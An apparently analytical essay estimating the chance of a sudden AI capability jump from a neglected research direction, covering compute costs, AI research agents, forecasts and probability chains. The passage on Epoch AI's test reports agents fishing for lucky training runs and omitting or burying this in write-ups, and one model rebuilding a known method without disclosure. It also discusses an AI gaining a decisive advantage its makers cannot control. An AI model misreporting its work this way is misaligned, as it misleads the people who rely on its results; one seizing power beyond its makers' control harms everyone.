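In the first two rows, the biggest system appears only when an established lab adopts the method. So even if outsiders made the discovery, the sudden jump could still come from a company that everyone was already watching.

The group could try to rent more chips before the secret gets out. If the lab has a million chips, the group has 1,000 and needs 10,000 to draw level. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for a month would cost $18 million, which several of the new start-ups could easily afford. The obstacle is more likely to be finding that many chips at short notice, since Radical Ventures describes guaranteed access as scarcer than money. If demand for LLMs collapsed, data-centre owners would probably rent their idle chips cheaply to anybody,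 so the overhang would help outsiders too.

To raise much more than that, the finders would have to show investors some results, and those investors could then tell others that the method works. Arrow described this difficulty.

### How a small group might stay ahead

The calculation assumes that more compute keeps improving the system. If performance levels off at an amount of compute that the group can afford, the group and the lab would have equally good systems, though the lab could still run a thousand times as many copies. The extra copies matter a great deal for work that divides easily, such as searching millions of programs for security flaws, but less if the contest depends on one difficult insight.

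Levelling off keeps the lab from pulling ahead, but the group has a lead of its own only if the method also stays secret. A team of 15 has far fewer people who could leak it than the Manhattan Project had. But Byrnes thinks much of the progress toward his new paradigm comes from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results online. Rivals might then already have most of the ideas they need, and could combine them once they heard that somebody had succeeded.

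Once the method is known, the finders would also face competition from the tens of thousands of others who Byrnes thinks could afford the training. In *Foom & Doom 1* he considers whether the first group could slow down and test its system carefully. It would need excellent secrecy and a big lead to "burn" on safety work, and he thinks this could realistically give it months but not years.

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that a decisive advantage for someone or something is hard to avoid. His argument relies on "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as profitable businesses nobody has started and chips nobody has secured or hacked. A far more competent mind would find many opportunities that people and weaker AI had missed, and the first such mind could use the chips it gained to get more. He concludes that a superhuman version could still outbid or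 crush all the mediocre ones, even if those had spread everywhere for five years before it arrived.

A decisive lead requires the first superhuman system to be far more capable than the second. A four-month lead is more than enough if going from a useful system to a superhuman one takes a few weeks, but if it takes two years, a rival lab with a million chips may be nearly equal when it matters. Byrnes's case for a decisive lead therefore depends, like his case for a sudden jump, on the disputed premise that very little research separates a useful system from a superhuman one.

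Even if an outside discovery produced a decisive lead, that lead might belong to the AI rather than to the finders. Byrnes describes an AI that could overpower all competition if it chose to. Its makers would share in that advantage only if the AI did what they wanted, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to ensure this.

### What AI agents do in AI research

The finders might also be AI systems working for an established lab. If agents can test ideas cheaply, a direction too unpromising to justify a year of a human researcher's time may become worth trying. In the earlier example, an inventor had to keep more than 20% of an idea's value for the attempt to be profitable. If agents cut the cost of the attempt to a tenth, that threshold falls to 2%.

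OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The tasks are ones that its researchers actually gave them, grouped by how long a person would have needed:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI used an updated method to compare months, and researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rise over seven months is still large, but it doesn't measure only improvement in the agents.

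A whole research project is much harder than any single task in it. If a project consisted of ten independent tasks with a 46% success rate each, agents working without help would complete about one project in 2,400. In practice people step in when an agent gets stuck, so the agents speed up OpenAI's research staff but don't yet replace it. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its people to keep the agents.

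In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, so a start-up with 20 researchers could match it for $12 million a year. AMI Labs could afford that, but it would be almost a quarter of everything Adaption Labs has raised. No start-up can buy the models that OpenAI hasn't released yet. In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink names early access to models and large budgets for running them as the two ways the leading labs could extend their lead in research.

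### Whether agents can find a new method

OpenAI's figures provide little evidence about whether agents can invent a better kind of AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more direct test by Epoch AI. Its researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a new technique for the later stages of LLM training. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The agents had to do everything from thinking of ideas to running and analysing the experiments.

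Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower and seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for training time and excluding gains from outside the rules.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This is a serious weakness in an agent used to explore neglected research directions, because few people know enough about those directions to spot a false success.

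Newer models did better but had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. Implementing an idea was evidently still difficult, even when it was already known.

This is one test with one target, and human researchers would often fail it too, since most attempts to invent a training technique produce nothing. The test was also easier than searching for a new paradigm, because the agents were improving LLMs and had a clear score to aim for. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly reports that agents had become good at research tasks with easily checked answers but, in its two case studies, couldn't handle more open-ended questions.

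Agents also seem to stay close to existing methods. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of AI that improves itself, reports that most agents in a test called AI4AI-Bench didn't change the core learning algorithm, which a new paradigm would have to replace. It also describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at making the next improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is very confident that AI will keep making huge improvements in engineering, but he writes in his newsletter Import AI that there is little evidence of paradigm-shifting insights.

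These judgements may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude for METR that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. In mathematics, AI has already found results where experts expected none.

### Multiplying faster than the supposed limit

The way children learn to multiply long numbers takes about n² steps for two numbers of n digits, because every digit of one meets every digit of the other. For millennia, mathematicians believed that this was the fastest way, as Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, recounts. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in Moscow, found a faster one. To multiply 1234 by 5678, he would split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The obvious method then needs four smaller products, but two of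 them matter only as a sum, which comes from a single multiplication:

12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = (12 + 34) × (56 + 78) − 12 × 56 − 34 × 78 = 2,840

The two products being subtracted are needed anyway, so the method needs three multiplications instead of four. Using the trick repeatedly reduces n² steps to about n^1.58.

Later methods treat a number's digits as a signal and apply the fast Fourier transform, which converts them into a form where each position can be multiplied separately. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used this to multiply two n-digit numbers in close to n log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was the best possible. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached it in 2019. An article on their work was titled *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019), but nobody had proved that a faster method was impossible.

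On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that goes below it. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, gives the new number of steps as roughly:

n × (log n)^(1 − 1.63 × 10⁻⁵⁵)

This formula saves around one step in 10⁵⁴ for numbers with 10⁸⁰ digits, about as many digits as there are atoms in the observable universe. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms "galactic", meaning they outperform existing ones only on inputs far too large for anyone to have. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but expects people who understood the new ideas to find some.

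A small improvement can be followed by a large one. The October release also included a Fourier transform algorithm that needed very slightly fewer than n log n operations. Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that the true minimum in the standard theoretical model is about n times the square root of log n (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). For a million samples, this reduces the factor multiplying n from about 20 to about 4.5, although constant factors could still make the method useless in practice.

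The multiplication algorithm was one of many results that day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the internal model that found them had tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. It very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole search cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At such prices there is little need to decide in advance which problems are hopeless, which is a big advantage in looking for things a whole field wrongly believes impossible.

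But a proof is much easier to check than a learning algorithm. Marcus (2026) argues in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that outsiders can't tell how far the system's success would extend beyond mathematics, because OpenAI said little about how it works. Epoch AI's test also shows how easily noise can be mistaken for progress in AI research.

Compute would not be much of an obstacle for a frontier lab testing neglected ideas. Giving each of 4,000 ideas as much compute as one of Epoch AI's agents had would take 12 million chip-hours, which is five days on 100,000 chips. A group with 1,000 chips would need 500 days. If short trials are enough to recognise a good direction, a lab that searches will probably find it before outsiders do. But a method that looks bad until it has far more data and compute would fail its trial, as neural networks would have in 1970.

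## How likely a sudden jump from a neglected direction is

Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will "jump" need to settle beforehand what would count. Suppose that a judge looks back from the end of 2036 over the previous ten years, and rules that a jump from a neglected direction has happened if both of these are true:

- The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose within three months by as much as it would usually rise in two years, going by the average rate over the two years before.
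- Most of that gain came from a research direction that got less than 1% of the frontier labs' research spending two years earlier.

Epoch AI puts the current rise in the best score at 14 points a year, or 3.5 points every three months. A sudden jump would require a rise of 28 points, two years' progress at that rate, in three months. The industry took 33 months to make a gain of roughly that size, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro. Between o1's release in December 2024 and June 2026, the largest rise in any three months was 6.6 points.

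The judge needs a broad index because single abilities jump fairly often. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

### A near miss in 2024

The launch of reasoning models almost met the condition on size. Before 12 September 2024 the best score was 130, and the index was rising by 6 points a year. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 on 17 December:

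(142.7 − 130) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.1 years

That took just over three months, so o1 missed the deadline by about five days. It is unclear whether o1 met the funding condition. It came from a frontier lab, but outsiders don't know whether the labs were spending even 1% of their research money on this kind of training in 2022.

People could also dispute the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If the best score was already rising by about 15 points a year that autumn, o1's gain equalled only ten months of progress. The judge should therefore decide in advance how to calculate the rate. The threshold will also rise if the whole field speeds up. If every lab doubled its pace, as Globaia reports that one has, a jump would need 56 points to qualify.

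This definition would miss some worrying events. A system like the eager 15-year-old that Sutskever imagines might know too little to score well. It might not get a score at all, because the index combines at least four benchmark results for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. The index also favours skills that labs target. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on four measures and found it on the three that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A second test, of how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar task, would detect some of the events that the definition misses.

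Some famous companies fall under the 1% limit, so a qualifying jump could come from one of them. AMI Labs, for example, raised $1.03 billion in its first round, about 0.26% of what the frontier labs have raised in total.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts set out to find sudden advances, so the ten large ones that Grace reports can't show how common they are. In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read up on each one, mostly in Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped:

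| Judgement | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Had a discontinuity | 19 |
| Might have had one | 13 |
| Probably had none | 18 |

He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the sample. He then guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which requires a large and robust jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to 10%.

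A jump at some point in a technology's history is much more likely than a jump in a given decade. Leaving out printing, Sempere's big jumps came on average 88 years after 1750 or after work on the technology began, whichever was later. That is about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. Over ten years, the chance for an average technology is then:

0.10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 1%

For AI he raised both numbers, to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and 2% a year if it does, partly because GPT-3 may have been one. He admits that he didn't do this in a principled way. His figures give:

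0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5.5%

Sempere's event is harder to achieve than the judge's because it requires a century of progress instead of two years, but easier in that the progress can come from anywhere, including the richest lab.

The sample also favors technologies that changed something, because those are the ones people remember and Wikipedia's editors list. Sempere suspected that his own interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them.

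A researcher from AI Impacts compared the list with the group's own work, which had covered seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere considered plausible big jumps and confirmed large jumps in three. If the same share of all 12 made large jumps, the rate would be about 5 in 50, close to Sempere's guess. But the researcher noted that some entries, such as robotics, contain many separate technologies. A category that broad will probably contain a jump even if jumps are rare, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. It isn't obvious whether "AI" is one technology or a category.

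Another reader doubted the exercise was useful at all, because with enough hindsight somebody can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, and the curve doesn't help people who never saw it. The reader asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan, which had cut itself off from most foreign contact until American warships arrived in 1853.

### What surveys and prediction markets ask

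The most quoted survey on the limits of LLMs comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A panel of 24 researchers covered 17 topics and also collected opinions from the wider community (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

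The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics. They could choose which topics to answer, and only 36% answered the questions in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The question also covered all current approaches, not just LLMs. Most importantly, it didn't cover what would happen next. A researcher who expects LLMs to stall and a replacement to then take 30 years of slow work would give the same answer as Byrnes.

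In the same survey, more than 60% of respondents thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. Symbolic methods get little money from companies, so if these researchers are right, industry is neglecting part of what such a system would need.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. But these dates don't show whether the final progress toward AGI will be gradual or sudden. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even forecasts as aggressive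 as *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

An earlier wave of the panel offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Bouchard (2025) objected to how the institute had framed the choice. Critics also noticed that the institute had asked panellists to guess how many of their colleagues would pick each scenario, then reported the average guess for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a probability. The institute changed the wording. Even a true probability of the rapid scenario would not show how likely a sudden jump is, because AI could reach that level by 2030 in one leap or in many steps.

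The 19 forecasters on a 2024 Metaculus question gave a 98% chance that transformers will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on Manifold with almost the same question, stood at 64%. A gap that wide suggests that neither number is very reliable. Whether the transformer survives is also a poor guide to the chance of a sudden jump, because a new training method could produce one without replacing the transformer, and a new design could replace it by being only slightly better.

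| Source | What it asks | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI survey | Will scaling current approaches produce AGI? | Limits of current methods |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | When will AGI exist? | Dates |
| Forecasting Research Institute, three scenarios | What will AI be like in 2030? | Speed |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Will transformers still lead? | Survival of one design |
| Sempere | How often do technologies jump? | Jumps, but not neglect |

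So only Sempere's count addresses jumps, and it isn't a survey of experts.

Experts' doubts about LLMs have also held up poorly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the computer-checked proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude came about a year later, in November 2026. Many panellists with low forecasts had written that LLMs were fundamentally incapable of this and that it would take an entirely new architecture. Those with high forecasts had correctly expected that better LLMs would do it by working with tools such as Lean.

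Coding forecasts were no more accurate. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5 and earlier models had solved 3 between them. Still, people who underestimate LLMs will tend to exaggerate the need for a different approach.

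### Four conditions in a row

Without a direct forecast, one can break the event into parts. Within ten years, somebody has to find an approach clearly better than improving LLMs. That approach has to start in a neglected direction and arrive as a sudden jump. For the result to be decisive, its finders also have to keep a lead that rivals can't close in time.

#### A better approach

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evolutions of the current paradigm from true shifts. Evolutions include continual learning and better memory, which large groups are already working on. Shifts would be completely new designs or training procedures, and the paper calls predicting them "near impossible". It also reports a fairly broad consensus that current methods need additions to reach AGI. Evolutions might supply all of those additions, so AGI and a new paradigm can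 still be forecast separately.

One crude method gives actual numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In the form that matches the essay's figures:

chance within t years = t ÷ (t + years since the last advance)

An estimate based on the transformer's age, nine years in 2026, gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and 53% within ten. The same method applied to modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, gives 38% within ten years. The essay argues that these estimates are too low because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. However, the method relies on two successes chosen in hindsight, so it can't support an estimate more precise than roughly 40–50% within ten years.

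Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that a new architecture will bring as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs. The transformer began with a modest gain in translation, so Altman could be right even without a sudden jump.

#### A neglected start

Genewein and colleagues think that paradigm shifts will probably come when the current approach reaches its limits. The Astral Codex Ten essay similarly argues that frontier labs won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with more compute. If LLMs stopped improving, the labs would spend a few months trying proposals they already had.

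The judge looks at spending two years before the jump, so the length of that search matters. A replacement that the labs found within months would still count as neglected, but one that took four years to find would not, because the labs would have spent heavily on it long before it succeeded.

#### A sudden arrival

Astral Codex Ten expects the next paradigm to take over where LLMs stop and improve at the same rate, with no jump. But the essay also says that the world has already scaled up compute, so a lab could quickly give a new method enough to train a model the size of a human brain. This compute overhang makes a jump more likely. The two claims are consistent only if the new method starts out not much better than LLMs.

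Sempere's figures imply a 1% to 5.5% chance of a jump over ten years. They cover every year, including those when nobody finds a major new approach, so the chance of a jump given such an approach should be higher. Among the advances the essay lists since 2010, reasoning came within five days of the judge's threshold, AlexNet was a jump of three years or more on its own contest, and the transformer and chatbots didn't obviously produce a jump on any broad measure.

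#### A lasting lead

Leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 stayed on top of the index for roughly a year, and that the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Rivals also copied earlier advances quickly, so a small group's chances look poor unless its method improves very fast.

### Three sets of inputs

The table turns these considerations into illustrative numbers, which are not odds that Byrnes, Christiano or anybody else has stated. Each probability is conditional on everything above it in the column having happened.

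| | Middle case | Byrnes's premises | Christiano's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds a clearly better approach | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| It starts in a neglected direction | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| It arrives as a jump | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Its finders keep a decisive lead | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Chance of a jump** | **3%** | **65%** | **0.6%** |
| **Chance of a decisive outsider** | **0.6%** | **39%** | **0.06%** |

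The chance of a jump is 108 times higher on Byrnes's premises than on Christiano's. Most of that comes from disagreement about suddenness. Starting from the middle case and changing one input at a time gives these chances of a jump:

| Input changed | To Christiano's value | To Byrnes's value |
|---|---|---|
| A better approach | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| A neglected start | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| A sudden arrival | 1.0% | 16% |

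Two people could therefore agree that LLMs will stall and that the solution lies in an obscure research programme, yet give very different odds of a sudden jump. Those odds depend mainly on how much work separates the first useful version of the new approach from one that beats every LLM, and less on the lead. Changing only that input moves the chance of a decisive outsider from 0.3% to 1.8%.

The figures in the column for Byrnes's premises also rest on a generous assumption about timing. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that his new paradigm would take 5 to 25 years. If every year in that range is equally likely, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is only about 30%. That reduces the chance of a jump from 65% to 22%, and of a decisive outsider from 39% to 13%.

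### Why the inputs depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies a long chain of probabilities. In the discussion beneath it, one reader suggested that cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production are strongly correlated, because firms build factories for products that sell. The authors agreed, and said that their 46% for chip production assumed success at the earlier steps and would otherwise be far lower. Another reader asked what the 60% for the first step referred to, since later steps seemed to count some of the same failures again.

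The same trap exists here. Suppose that somebody gives Byrnes's premises and Christiano's a 50% chance each, using the inputs in the table. The right answer is the average of the two results:

(64.8% + 0.6%) ÷ 2 ≈ 33%

Averaging each input first and then multiplying gives half as much:

0.65 × 0.6 × 0.425 ≈ 17%

The shortcut fails because the steps share a cause. If a simple and powerful learning algorithm exists, somebody is more likely to find it, the big labs are more likely to have overlooked it, and it is more likely to improve quickly. Anyone who reaches the step "a neglected approach has clearly beaten LLMs" should already have moved towards Byrnes's view. The shortcut gives 6% for the decisive outsider, when the right answer is 19%.

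Even a small credence in Byrnes's premises accounts for most of the probability of a jump. Someone who gives them 10% and Christiano's 90% should put that probability at 7%, with more than nine-tenths of it coming from Byrnes's premises. The middle case of 3% corresponds to giving Byrnes's premises about 4%. With those weights, a jump would be strong evidence for Byrnes's premises, so the chance of keeping the lead afterwards should be about 0.5 instead of 0.2. The chance of a decisive outsider would then be 1.5%, more than twice the figure in the table.

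Long chains can also make an event look too unlikely by leaving out other routes to it. This one leaves out jumps within LLM research and from directions that already get more than 1% of the money. An estimate of sudden progress from any source would need to include those jumps, and o1 is some evidence that they are more common than jumps from neglected directions.

### Observations that should change the estimate

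The clearest sign that a better approach exists would be a small model that matches much larger ones after training on a fraction of the data. Firms already improve small models by training them on larger models' answers, so the result would count only if the small model learned without such answers. By the Chinchilla formula, making a model larger can cut the data it needs by at most about fourfold, so the new approach should save more than that. A second group should also reproduce the result at several model sizes, tuning the old method as much as the new one.

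A simple calculation shows how much such a result could matter. Suppose that it is five times as likely if Byrnes's premises are true as if Christiano's are, which is an invented figure. Somebody who had given Byrnes 4% should move to:

(0.04 × 5) ÷ (0.04 × 5 + 0.96) ≈ 17%

The chance of a jump then rises from about 3% to about 12%. Continual learning in ordinary LLMs would lower the chance. If a model can work at a company for a year and get better at the job as a new employee does, one of the main reasons to expect a different approach disappears.

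Whether the approach starts in a neglected direction depends on where funding goes. If a frontier lab moved a few percent of its research compute to brain-like learning or symbolic methods, a later success there would be less surprising. A direction that passes the 1% limit in 2027 and stays above it can't produce a qualifying jump from 2029 onwards. If LLM scores flattened for a year despite larger budgets, a better approach would become more valuable, but the labs would also start looking for it, making neglect less likely.

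The most useful evidence about suddenness is a record of poor but improving results. A method that improves steadily for two years while still losing to LLMs gives investors time to respond, and probably won't jump. Forecasters should worry much more about a method that makes no progress in small trials and then gains several years' worth of skill from ten times the compute. Another near miss like o1 should also worry them, even if it came from a large lab, because it would show that the index can move that fast. A lack of public results is weak evidence either way, since a secret project would produce none.

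A lasting lead should be less likely if other groups can reproduce a surprising new method within weeks of reading about it. It should be more likely if a start-up with unusual results stops publishing, turns down very large offers and rents tens of thousands of chips without a product to run on them.
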